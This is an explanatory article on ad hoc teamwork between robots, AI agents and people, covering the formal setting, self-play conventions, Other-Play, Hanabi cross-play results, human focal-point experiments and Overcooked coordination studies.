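# Ad hoc teamwork between people and robots: cooperating without a shared policy

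## What ad hoc teamwork is

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with previously unknown partners, without joint training or an agreed protocol. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics study it because many machines will have to work with people, or with machines from other makers, that had no part in their development. For example, a robot and a person who have never met may have to carry a table through a door. The table does not fit through flat, so they have to tilt it, and one of them has to go first, walking backwards. The robot's designer knows the table and the door, but not which way this person will tilt the table or whether she will go first or wait for the robot to do so.

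At every moment the robot receives an *observation*, such as a camera image of the table top and the person's shoulders, along with a reading from a force sensor in its wrist. The table hides her feet, so the observation covers only part of the *state* of the scene. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action (step, tilt, lift, stop) from what it has observed so far. The person also has a policy, in the sense that what she has seen and felt guides what she does next, although nobody has written it down. The *joint policy* is the list of both team members' policies.

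The designer expresses the task as a *reward*, a number the team receives at each step. The team might receive 1 when the table clears the doorway and lose a small amount each time the table hits the frame. The *return* is the total reward over one attempt, or episode, usually discounted so that earlier rewards count for more. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a clean passage at step 10 gives a return of about 0.35, and the same passage at step 20 gives about 0.12. *Reinforcement learning* is a common way to find a policy with a high return. The training program tries actions, records the resulting rewards, and shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns, often over millions of steps.

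### The formal setting

The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

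Two people at either end of a table need a larger model, because each chooses their own actions and each sees something different. The usual one has the unwieldy name of decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of

⟨N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Oᵢ}, {Zᵢ}, r, γ⟩

where N is the set of agents, S the set of states, and Aᵢ the actions open to agent i. The transition function T gives the probability of the next state once all the agents have acted. Agent i never receives the state itself, only an observation from its own set Oᵢ, which the function Zᵢ produces from the state. The single reward function r applies to the whole team. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, use a more general model, the partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent has a reward function rᵢ of its own. Setting all the rᵢ equal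 gives back the team with one shared reward.

Write π₁ for the robot's policy and π₂ for the person's. The expected return of the pair is

J(π₁, π₂) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E is the average over everything that chance decides. A designer who trains the whole team looks for the pair (π₁, π₂) that makes J as large as possible, and may settle on the robot going first or on the robot going second, whichever the training happens to reach. In ad hoc teamwork the designer chooses π₁ and nothing else. The agent with this policy is the *learner*, and every other team member, human or machine, is a *partner*.

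If the designer knew π₂, and π₂ never changed, the difficulty would mostly disappear. The designer could treat the person's movements as part of the environment, like the weight of the table, and compute a *best response*, the policy that earns the highest return with that partner. But π₂ is unknown, and J(π₁, π₂) has no single value until someone specifies which partners the learner might meet.

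### A definition and a test

In 2010, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues set out the standard form of the problem in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. They challenged other researchers to create an autonomous agent able to "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every member can contribute. Their opening example involves only people. A cyclist falls in a park in a foreign country, and several strangers run to help. Somebody should call an ambulance and somebody should check the victim's breathing, but none of them knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and they do not all speak the same language. Each has to judge what the others can do and choose a role accordingly. For example, a person with first-aid training should examine the victim unless one of the others turns out to be a doctor.

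Stone and colleagues also specified how to compare two candidate learners. The tester starts with a range of tasks and a pool of competent partners. A partner is competent if, for every task, the pool contains some team that includes that partner and has an expected score of at least a set minimum. The tester then repeatedly picks a task, draws a team that reaches the minimum on it, removes one member at random, and runs the task once with each candidate in the empty place. The candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc partner.

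Because the original team could do the job, the tester knows that the task was achievable before the swap. The result, however, depends on the pool. A carrying robot that does well with a pool of patient adults may do badly with removal workers in a hurry, and the procedure gives no ranking that holds for both groups. Stone and colleagues let the designer know the pool in advance. They also allow it to be infinite, in which case it is defined by a set of limits, such as no partner moving faster than two metres per second. The learner still does not know which members of the pool it is working with on a given run.

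*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, a later paper by Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), restates the problem in terms of its inputs and output. The designer starts with a task, some knowledge of the environment, a description of the learner's abilities, and a list of partners with a possibly incomplete account of each one's goals and skills. From these, the designer has to produce one policy, which may be fixed or may adapt during the task. The survey separates this from *zero-shot coordination*, which in the narrow sense means success at a first meeting between agents trained separately by the same method. Mirsky and colleagues treat that as a special case in which all agents have identical rewards. The wider problem is the relevant one here because human partners are not products of a shared training method.

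### Three assumptions

Mirsky and colleagues characterise ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions: no prior coordination, no control over partners, and a common goal.

No prior coordination means that the learner and its partners cannot agree on anything before the task begins, and nobody can assign them roles or train them together in advance. This excludes most earlier work on machine teams, including ordinary robot soccer, where one group programs all the players and can build in what Stone and colleagues call "locker room agreements". The learner may still have knowledge about its partners. In a pick-up game of soccer, players can treat a fast stranger as a probable striker, and a robot that helps carry furniture can start from a general model of how people move it. It is less clear how much communication can be fixed in advance. Mirsky and colleagues list shared communication protocols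 among the things an ad hoc team lacks, yet they also include work on Hanabi, a card game in which the rules fix the hints that players may give. One way to reconcile the two is that partners can know what channel they share without knowing how the others will use it.

Under the assumption of no control, the designer cannot rewrite a partner's policy, change how a partner learns, or alter the properties of the environment. The learner can change the state, for example by picking up a box, but not how much the other agents can see. Zorzi and colleagues give the example of a warehouse where the designer controls only one robot because the others run proprietary software. Some of the others slow down to avoid crashes, while some drive fast and recklessly. The designer's robot should then speed up near a cautious robot and take more care near a reckless one.

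An agent that cannot control its partner's policy can still influence what the partner does. Stone and colleagues illustrate this with a small mathematical case from separate work by Stone and Kraus. Two agents take turns choosing among three slot-machine arms and share the winnings. The learner knows the average payoff of every arm. Its partner knows none of them, cannot reach the best arm, and always pulls whichever of the other two has paid more on average so far. Suppose the arms pay 10, 8 and 2 on average, and the partner's only pull of the 8 arm paid nothing. The partner will now keep pulling the 2 arm. If the learner pulls the 8 arm once instead of the best arm, it loses about 2. But the partner sees the result, will probably switch, and then earns about 6 more on each of its later turns. Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how many turns remain.

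A person carrying a table can be influenced in the same way, since she feels every push and pull through the wood. Some methods do not allow for such a partner. The algorithm of Zorzi and colleagues, for instance, relies on partners whose choices do not depend on the learner's new policy and do not change between when the data is collected and when it is used. The definition of ad hoc teamwork has no such restriction and includes partners who learn during the task.

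Stone and colleagues had in mind agents with a common goal and "perfectly aligned" interests, like the strangers around the cyclist. Mirsky and colleagues loosened this assumption to allow partners with extra goals of their own, or even quite different rewards, as long as these do not conflict with the shared task. A striker with a bonus for each goal scored may dribble when a pass looks better, but still be trying to win the match. The person with the table may also want to avoid straining her back. The assumption still excludes a partner who wants the table to stay where it is.

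### When goals only partly overlap

People often pursue goals that are similar but separate, neither fully shared nor opposed. Taylor-Davies and colleagues observe that almost all research gives the learner and its partners the same reward function, though the definition of ad hoc teamwork does not require it. A learner developed that way has no reason to consider whether cooperation is worth attempting.

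In one model of ad hoc teamwork, each agent, including the learner, has its own set of goals, some of which need two agents and others only one. A goal is worth pursuing if the learner gains from it and can achieve it, either alone or because a partner shares it. A partner may share all of the learner's goals (full overlap), some of them (partial overlap) or none (no overlap). The learner can go wrong by pursuing goals that bring it no reward, waiting for help that will not come, or working alone when help is available.

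The experiments used two simple grid worlds. In one, two agents each earn a reward of 1 by standing together on a corner tile that both value, and either can earn 0.2 alone by going to the centre. In the other, agents collect fruit, some of which takes two agents to pick, and they may want different kinds. When goals overlapped fully or partly in the corner game, every method came close to a reference policy given both agents' goals. When no goals overlapped, all the methods did considerably worse and sometimes went to corners where the partner would never join them. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no model of its partner picked the correct tile less than 30% of the time.

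Taylor-Davies and colleagues' method, GRILL, learns how to carry out goals by imitating recorded behaviour and learns which goal to choose by reinforcement learning. In the fruit game, it pursued worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time in all three conditions. This was an improvement on the older methods, but GRILL passed up cooperation slightly more often than they did when a partner was available.

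These are small simulations with two agents, both of which could see the whole grid. The learner also received a noisy signal of its partner's goals, which a person carrying a table does not supply. In the fruit game, a variant of GRILL that also learned to predict the partner's actions earned only 5.5% more than the plain version when the signal was fairly clear, but 142.6% more when the experimenters removed the signal. These percentages compare two versions of one method and don't show how well either did in absolute terms. The larger advantage makes sense because, without the signal, behaviour is the only evidence of what a partner is trying to do. Without an assumed common goal, the robot therefore has to establish whether the person is taking the table through this door or only moving it out of the way before it can decide how to coordinate.

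### From opponent classes to pick-up soccer

Early work in the field dealt with opponents as much as partners. Mirsky and colleagues trace the field to two papers, the older of which is by Michael Rovatsos and Marco Wolf, from 2002. For large, open systems in which an agent keeps meeting strangers, they proposed sorting the strangers into classes so that the agent need not learn about each one from scratch. They tested the method, called ADHOC, on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a repeated game in which each player can cooperate with or exploit the other. *Multiagent Learning for Open Systems* (Rovatsos, Weiß and Wolf, 2003) describes ADHOC as a heuristic for classifying opponents. Much of the later work on partners also fits strangers to known classes.

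Michael Bowling and Peter McCracken extended the question to teams in 2005 by studying what they called impromptu teams in simulated robot soccer. An agent joined a group of players it knew nothing about, and its playbook differed from theirs. They tested two ways for the newcomer to fit in. One adapted its choice of plays over time, and the other predicted which roles its teammates would take.

Stone and colleagues proposed in 2010 that RoboCup, the annual robot soccer tournament, should stage pick-up games with real robots. The first drop-in challenge took place in 2013, across three leagues. According to MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues, who took part in the work, the organisers formed sides from randomly chosen entrants, and nobody knew their partners or opponents before a game started. Players could exchange messages using a standard protocol.

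RoboCup's *2015 Drop-in Player Strategies* (2015) includes some entrants' descriptions of their approaches. The Nao Devils, from Dortmund, had their robot play as goalkeeper if it started near its own goal and as a field player otherwise. Another team sent its partners most of its data but did not check the data it received, and admitted that this made good decisions difficult. The same team attributed much of its success in these games to low-level behaviour, meaning skills such as walking and kicking. A robot can apparently do well with unfamiliar teammates by being good at soccer, even if it adjusts little to them. There is less room for this when two partners carry a table, because neither can get through the door without the other.

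## How joint training produces a shared convention

A manufacturer that wants two of its own robots to carry the table can train them together, usually by *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, one program has access to the full state of the scene and to both robots' observations and actions, and it adjusts the two policies to raise their joint return. After training, each robot acts only on its own observations. In *self-play*, the standard form of such training, an agent learns by acting with copies of itself or with team members that learn at the same time.

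A small calculation shows where self-play leads. Assume the table fits through the door only if both robots tilt it the same way. Let p be the probability that the front robot tilts it to the left and q the same probability for the rear robot, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The expected return is

J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and it changes with p at a rate of 2q − 1. If both robots start near one half and the rear robot happens to favour left slightly, with q at 0.52, the front robot gains by tilting left more often. The program therefore raises p. That makes left the better choice for the rear robot too, so q rises, and the process continues until both robots tilt left every time. Had q started at 0.48, both would have ended up tilting right. The difference comes from the random numbers with which the program sets up the two policies before training.

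Both outcomes earn the maximum return of 1. Each is a *convention*, one of several workable ways to coordinate, each of which succeeds only if all team members follow it. A newcomer who knew the full formal model of the task could work out that the robots must tilt the table the same way, but not which way these two have learned.

*Cross-play* exposes the problem by pairing agents from separate training runs. If run A produces the policies π₁ᴬ and π₂ᴬ, and run B produces π₁ᴮ and π₂ᴮ, the cross-play score is the average of J(π₁ᴬ, π₂ᴮ) and J(π₁ᴮ, π₂ᴬ). When training is equally likely to produce left or right, half of the mixed pairs get stuck in the doorway. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same result for robots that swerve left or right to avoid each other and crash half the time. Self-play does not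 have this weakness in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. It doesn't matter which optimal policy training finds in these games, because each one does equally well against every optimal opponent.

### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduced the problem to a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They receive 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. If the levers are identical, they can only guess, and their expected reward is 0.1.

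Now suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. Self-play maximises the return of the training pair, so its agents settle on one of the other nine levers and receive 1 with their own training partner. Two agents from separate runs match with probability 1/9, so they receive about 0.11 on average. They would get 0.9 if both chose the 0.9 lever.

Hu and colleagues' algorithm, Other-Play, chooses the 0.9 lever. The designer first lists the task's symmetries, which are relabellings of states, actions and observations that leave the transition probabilities, rewards and observation function unchanged. For example, if a robot has to reach the middle of a square room, mirroring the room and swapping the commands for left and right doesn't change the task. In the lever game, every reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but no symmetry moves the 0.9 lever.

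Self-play looks for the policies that maximise J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random, with all symmetries equally likely, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. Suppose both policies choose the third lever. After a random reshuffle, the partner's lever is equally likely to be any of the nine, so the average return is 1/9. If both policies choose the 0.9 lever, no reshuffle separates them and the return is 0.9. In practice, the training program gives each agent its own randomly relabelled copy of the task in every episode. Across 30 training runs, Other-Play agents earned 0.9 both with their training partners and with strangers.

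Hu and colleagues also argued that two designers who share no labels cannot do better than both using Other-Play. Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which assumes that only one policy maximises the Other-Play objective. For example, suppose two players each choose between two identical levers twice, and see each other's first choice before making the second. If they match in the first round, they can both stay or both switch, and either rule guarantees a second match. Reshuffling the levers affects neither rule, so one training run may learn to stay and another to switch.

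Treutlein and colleagues repaired the algorithm by adding a rule for breaking such ties, and proved that the repaired version is optimal for the formal problem. They then concluded that the formal problem was the wrong one, because a tie-breaking rule is an arbitrary agreement made in advance, which zero-shot coordination is supposed to do without. They proposed that designers share only the general idea of a learning algorithm, and no code, parameters or random seeds.

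### Scores in Hanabi

The larger test in 2020 was Hanabi, in which players cooperate to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own. A player can spend a hint to point out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. The game ends after three wrongly played cards. Self-play agents learn to give hints private meanings. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), a hint of "blue" means "play the first card from the left", which is very useful to a partner who knows the code.

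Hu and colleagues used the 120 ways of reordering Hanabi's five colours as their symmetries. They added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), at the time the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. In some versions, they also trained the agents to predict whether each of their own cards was playable. For each method they trained twelve agents, using four network designs with three random seeds each, and every pair played 10,000 games.

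| Training method | Average score with own training partner | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so a designer could not tell from them which agents could play with a stranger. In one mismatched SAD pair, the first agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card" and the second read it as "play your second card". Other-Play removed codes of this kind with almost no loss in self-play score. Card prediction helped even more on its own, although it uses no symmetries. Hu and colleagues attribute this to agents relying more on what they know about the cards.

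Some private codes survived Other-Play. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours does not disrupt this code because it treats them all alike. The simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly across runs under Other-Play, and scores fell as the networks became more complicated.

Later methods tried to avoid depending on a list of symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that the symmetries are computationally hard to find. They trained a ladder of policies, each a best response to the one below, and got competitive results by training all the levels at once. Hu and colleagues had tried such ladders in 2020, as well as training with a population of agents, but neither produced high cross-play scores. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) has the program learn the symmetries, including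 some that go beyond relabelling. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) describe a method that converges to a single policy whatever the starting point. The agent interprets past actions as if they came from a fixed reference policy. If that policy acts at random, a hint of "blue" means only that the cards are blue.

By 2026, the best cross-play scores in Hanabi between training runs that differed only in their random seed came from an ordinary learning algorithm with an unusually large bonus for acting unpredictably during training. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Forkel and colleagues. The 2020 scores therefore no longer show how well agents can play Hanabi, though they still demonstrate the problem.

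### Degrees of synchronisation

Policies are *synchronised* if they were fixed or trained together, so that each team member can rely on how the others will act. They can be synchronised to different degrees, and in a single round of a lever-pulling game, the best lever depends on the degree.

| What the two players share | What the learner knows about its partner | Best choice | Expected reward |
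|---|---|---|---|
| A joint policy | Which lever it will pull | The agreed lever | 1 |
| A training method designed for strangers | It will avoid arbitrary choices | The 0.9 lever | 0.9 |
| No method, but the learner has a list of partner types (nine self-play agents, one for each equal lever) | It is one of the nine, all equally likely | Any of the nine equal levers | 0.11 |
| Only the task | Nothing specific | Depends on the partner | No single value |

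The middle rows follow a comparison by Treutlein and colleagues. The 0.9 lever is the right choice when the partner has also prepared for strangers, but it earns nothing with any of the nine self-play agents. A learner that excels at the narrow form of zero-shot coordination can therefore be the worst possible partner for an agent that has not prepared in the same way.

The third row looks better if the game has several rounds. After seeing its partner pull a lever once, the learner knows which of the nine types it has met and can earn 1 in every later round, provided the partner doesn't change. If the two share only a task, the learner has no list of types to check against, and a human partner may well try another lever after a failed round. A robot carrying a table with a person is close to this last case, since it has at most a general model of how people move furniture.

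### Teams that are partly synchronised

One team can also mix these degrees. If two robots from the same maker help a stranger move a sofa, the robots know each other's policies but not the stranger's. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a warehouse where lifting a box takes three robots, some from company A and the rest from company B. In the paper's model, each episode draws a team of M agents, with N from the set that the designer controls and M − N from outside. When N = 1, this is ordinary ad hoc teamwork, and when N = M, it is ordinary joint training.

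Wang and colleagues use a simple game to show that building one good ad hoc agent and installing it in every robot the designer controls can waste an advantage. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if the choices add up to exactly 1. Agents the designer doesn't control choose 1 with probability 1/3. A single controlled agent playing with two of them wins with probability 4/9 whichever number it chooses, because their choices are equally likely to add up to 0 or to 1.

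Now suppose the designer controls two of the three. If both run the same ad hoc policy and choose independently, each does best to choose 1 with probability 1/3, and the team still wins 4/9 of the time. But if the designer has one always choose 1 and the other always choose 0, the team wins whenever the outsider chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time. The designer can assign these two roles arbitrarily beforehand. The convention does no harm here because the outsider does not need to know it.

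Wang and colleagues also provide evidence of private conventions outside card games. They trained teams with five learning algorithms to obtain outside partners for a pursuit task and for battles in the video game StarCraft II. The teams were incompatible with one another, even when they were trained with the same algorithm.

### What people do with the levers

Other-Play treats the nine equal levers as interchangeable because no difference between them affects the reward. A person standing in front of them may also notice that one lever is red, at the end of the row, or closest to her hand. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded such features, while noting that people often coordinate on them. In the classic example, two friends who have lost each other in New York City must each decide where to look for the other. They choose a *focal point*, an option that stands out to both because of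 what they have in common.

Economists have had people play games much like the lever game for money. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) discusses a version with three options that pay each player 10, 10 and 9 if they match. If nothing distinguishes the two 10s, players who each pick one of them match half the time and earn 5 on average, so 9 is the better choice, for the same reason that the 0.9 lever is.

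Whether people find that argument depends on how they reason. Under *team reasoning*, a player asks which pair of choices would be best for both players and does their part, which here means choosing the 9. Under *level-k reasoning*, a player starts by imagining a partner who picks at random. Against that partner, a 10 is worth more than the 9, so the player chooses a 10. A player who expects their partner to do this also chooses a 10.

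Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested the two theories in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with conflicting results. A typical game had four options paying 10 and one paying 9. According to Faillo and colleagues, large majorities in Amsterdam chose the 9, but people in Nottingham spread their choices almost evenly over all five options, which fits neither theory. The participants had also played games in which only the labels differed. In Amsterdam those labels made one option the odd one out, which may have put people in the habit of looking for the odd one. A robot that always chose the 9 would have matched most people in Amsterdam, but no fixed choice would have matched much more than a fifth of people in Nottingham.

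Faillo and colleagues ran eighteen different games in which people saw three circles of the same colour, each marked with its payoffs. People were less likely to use team reasoning when the best joint choice paid less than each alternative taken on its own, as the 0.9 lever does. They were more likely to use it when that choice gave the two players more equal payoffs than the alternatives did. In an earlier experiment that Faillo and colleagues cite, everyone chose the option that paid both players 6 over two others that paid one player 6 and the other 7.

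Labels can overcome the symmetry argument, but only if people almost always agree on which 10 stands out. Suppose each player independently favours one particular 10 with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. They match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which must reach 0.9 for following the label to do as well as choosing the 9. Faillo and colleagues calculate that q would have to be about 0.95. A single red lever among grey ones might produce that much agreement, but position in a row of grey levers probably would not.

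Hu and colleagues tested this directly with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, without being told anything about either. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. In comparisons using the same shuffled deck, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 cases and worse in 3.

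This is good evidence that the Other-Play agent was the better partner, though the self-play agent was downloaded from earlier work and may have differed in other ways. The scores also count the points a team had when it lost its last life, though stricter rules would give zero. Cross-play was a poor guide to how badly the self-play agent would do with people. The agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, more than twice its score with people.

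Language-model agents read a description of the task in words, so labels can influence them too. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can signal with a light at no penalty, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the partner sees the animal. If the players haven't agreed what the light means, removing the wall is the best choice and guarantees a net 5 points. Pairs of different models scored well below that. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat, while GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean a dog, and each model's explanation described its own reading as the usual or natural one.

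Renaming the signals "red light" and "blue light" or translating the description into German changed what several models did, although the payoffs stayed the same. Newer models were not reliably better. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Performance improved when Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents the same short text of general principles for coordinating, and in the cat and dog game the agents then consistently took the safe 5. In terms of the four degrees, the text moves the agents from sharing only a task towards sharing a method. A designer can arrange this more easily between machines than with a member of the public.

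### Coordinating on what both can see

Other-Play doesn't help agents coordinate when no option is unique. If all ten levers give a reward of 1, it removes the arbitrary conventions and the agents have to guess. People can often agree on a lever on the spot, for example when one person looks at it until the other does too. Psychologists call this *joint attention*, and Benintendi and colleagues built a training method called MATE around it.

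Each MATE agent has an attention map, a grid of weights showing which parts of its image of the scene its network is using most. At every step, the agent also receives its partner's map from the previous step. Training uses Other-Play, so the two agents see differently relabelled scenes, and the program translates the partner's map to fit the receiver's view. A further training term adds up each agent's attention over each visible object and rewards the agent for attending to the objects its partner will attend to next. Without this term, the agents could exchange maps without attaching a common meaning to them.

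The simplest test was a game with five cards. Two agents had seven steps to exchange attention maps, then each privately picked a card, earning 1 if they picked the same one. Guessing would earn 0.2. Over 48 training runs, self-play agents scored perfectly with their own partners but no better than chance with strangers. Other-Play agents scored at chance with both. MATE agents scored 0.872 with their own partners and 0.823 with strangers. When Benintendi and colleagues removed any one of the map exchange, the training term for objects, or Other-Play itself, scores with strangers fell back to chance.

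In a second game, two agents had 50 steps to collect eight apples on a grid, and picking up each apple took both of them. Several apples were usually equally good targets, so the agents had to quickly settle on the same one. In cross-play, MATE scored 0.446 and ordinary self-play scored 0.229. The third test used OvercookedV2, a version of a cooking game that other researchers have used to pair agents with people. Only one of the two cooks could see the recipe. MATE had the highest cross-play score, 132.2, compared with 116.8 for Other-Play and 125.3 for the method with the large bonus for unpredictability. That last score had a standard error of 14.4, so MATE's lead over that method could easily be chance. The cooks' fields of view overlapped for only about 262 of the 400 steps, which limited how much shared attention could help.

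MATE agents were paired only with other MATE agents, so these results belong in the second row of the table of levers. The agents had no common convention about cards or apples, but they shared a channel for sending attention maps and a training method that gave the maps a meaning. Training also required a detector that marks the relevant objects. A person carrying a table cannot send an attention map, so a robot would have to estimate from camera images where she is looking. Benintendi and colleagues did not test the method with people.

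## Why a person cannot be treated as a jointly trained partner

A manufacturer can train two of its own robots together until they always tilt the table to the left. It could try the same thing with a robot and a person by simulating the person, training the pair, and selling the robot with its half of the joint policy. This treats the customer as if she had taken part in the training. The argument against doing so has four premises:

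1. The robot and the person have not trained together.
2. People do the same task in different ways, and some of those ways are incompatible.
3. One person does not reliably repeat what she did before.
4. A policy fitted to one way of doing the task can fail with another.

The conclusion is that the robot needs a policy that works across the plausible range of human behaviour.

The robot and the person have not trained together, so they can't rely on a shared convention. People carry tables in different ways, so the designer can't compute a best response to a single way. Each person's behavior also varies, so the robot can't watch a new partner once and then keep to a matching policy. This variation matters because a fitted policy doesn't work tolerably well with everybody.

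No policy does well with every conceivable partner, so the goal covers only plausible ones. To decide what to expect, a designer needs to know the sources of variation, of which there are at least four. People differ from one another in habit, strength and skill. They make errors and have biases, such as misjudging the width of the door or protecting one table leg at the expense of speed. One person changes over time, for example by tiring on the third trip. People also adapt to the robot.

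A person could pause in a doorway for several reasons, and the robot should respond differently to each. If she always pauses there, the robot should wait. If she is tired, it should slow down for the rest of the job. If she has learned that the robot usually goes first, it should go, or both will stand still.

### An early test in a simulated kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) began *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* by observing that an agent that expects perfect play gains from human error in a competitive game but suffers from it in a cooperative one. Suppose the agent in a competitive game chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points. It may get 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, it might choose a move that leads to 8 points if its partner also plays well, but both may get 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

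To test this, they built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks move around a small grid. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. There were five kitchens:

- *Cramped Room* is a small shared space where the cooks easily collide.
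- *Asymmetric Advantages* puts one cook in a better position to fill the pots and the other in a better position to deliver soup.
- *Coordination Ring* is a loop that both cooks have to travel around.
- *Forced Coordination* separates the cooks so that neither can serve a dish alone.
- *Counter Circuit* is a longer loop, where passing onions across the central counter saves carrying them around it.

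The researchers compared three main kinds of agent. The first trained by self-play, and the second trained in a population of three agents, with copies of the best one periodically replacing the worst. The third learned to play with a model built by *behaviour cloning*, which means training a model to imitate recorded human actions. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and used half of the recordings to train this model. They used the other half to train a second model, which stood in for a person in the first round of tests.

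The agents that had trained only with other agents scored very well with each other. When paired with the stand-in for a person, they scored far lower and struggled to match an agent that imitated people. The stand-in's weaker play explained only part of the drop, because an agent trained directly with the stand-in scored much higher with it. The agent trained with the first human model came closer to that higher score.

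Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, and each person was paired with only one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model did better than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two kitchens. Across all five kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01).

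These results exclude 41 games in which participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find out what would break it. When Carroll and colleagues included those games, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). This less favourable analysis is also relevant because people will test a home robot's limits too, especially in its first week.

The experiment supports only part of the argument. It shows that a model of human play is a better training partner than a copy of the agent. It doesn't show that a robot has to train with a wide range of people, because the successful agent trained with a single model in each kitchen. Each model blended the habits of several players and acted less predictably than a self-play agent, but Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* that models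 of this kind reproduce only a narrow part of what people do in these kitchens.

### How much people differ from one another

In Coordination Ring, the cooks can adopt a convention of moving clockwise or anticlockwise. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their self-play and population-trained agents usually expected one direction for any given part of the job, while people had no such preference. When an agent and a person met head-on, the agent kept walking into the person until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model could lead or follow. When it carried onions to the pot, for example, it tended to adapt to the route the person had chosen.

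*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a later study of 25 people in the same kitchen. The researchers looked at situations where the right move depends on the convention in use, and checked which convention best explained what people did in each. They concluded that people followed several conventions, and attributed their agent's success partly to its having trained with more than one of them.

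People may also want different things. Yu and colleagues added a kitchen called Distant Tomato, which has recipes for onion soup and tomato soup. The tomatoes are farther away, so a team that wants the highest score should cook only onion soup. But a person may dislike onions or just decide to make tomato soup. If her partner adds an onion to her tomatoes, the mixed soup earns nothing.

In simulation, agents from three earlier methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3 points with a scripted partner that continually put tomatoes in the pot. These agents had trained with varied partners, but those partners all tried to maximise the game's score. An agent that had also trained with partners who had preferences of their own scored 277.9 with the same scripted partner. That partner was an extreme case, so the size of the difference is weak evidence of how the agents would compare when paired with ordinary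 people.

Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, then played with the agents. The people in Distant Tomato varied in their preference for onions or tomatoes, even when the researchers asked them to score as highly as possible. The agents from the earlier methods put an ingredient in the wrong pot about 0.4 times per game. The agent that had trained with varied preferences did so 0.21 times, and it was the only one that ever correctly added a tomato to a pot already containing some. With people who preferred onions, it scored 340 points and the other three scored from 325 to 344, so being able to help the tomato cooks reduced its score with the onion cooks little, if at all.

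One objection is that many tasks have only one sensible method, and two of the original kitchens seem to be examples. For *OvercookedV2* (2025), Gessler, Ellis and colleagues trained ten self-play agents separately for each kitchen, then paired agents from different training runs. In Cramped Room, agents averaged 259 points with their own training partner and 257 with one from another run. In Asymmetric Advantages, both averages were 278. Gessler and colleagues suggest that these kitchens have few high-scoring strategies, so separate runs all arrive at compatible ones.

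People don't necessarily adopt the methods that agents learn in self-play. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents use only the top pot, while people used both. The agent would wait by the top pot for someone to collect the soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. Gessler and colleagues tried out the agents published by Carroll's group in the Cramped Room layout. If a person left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion, though they could do every step needed to make another soup. This observation was informal, but it is a reason not to take good cross-play scores as proof that a task has only one method.

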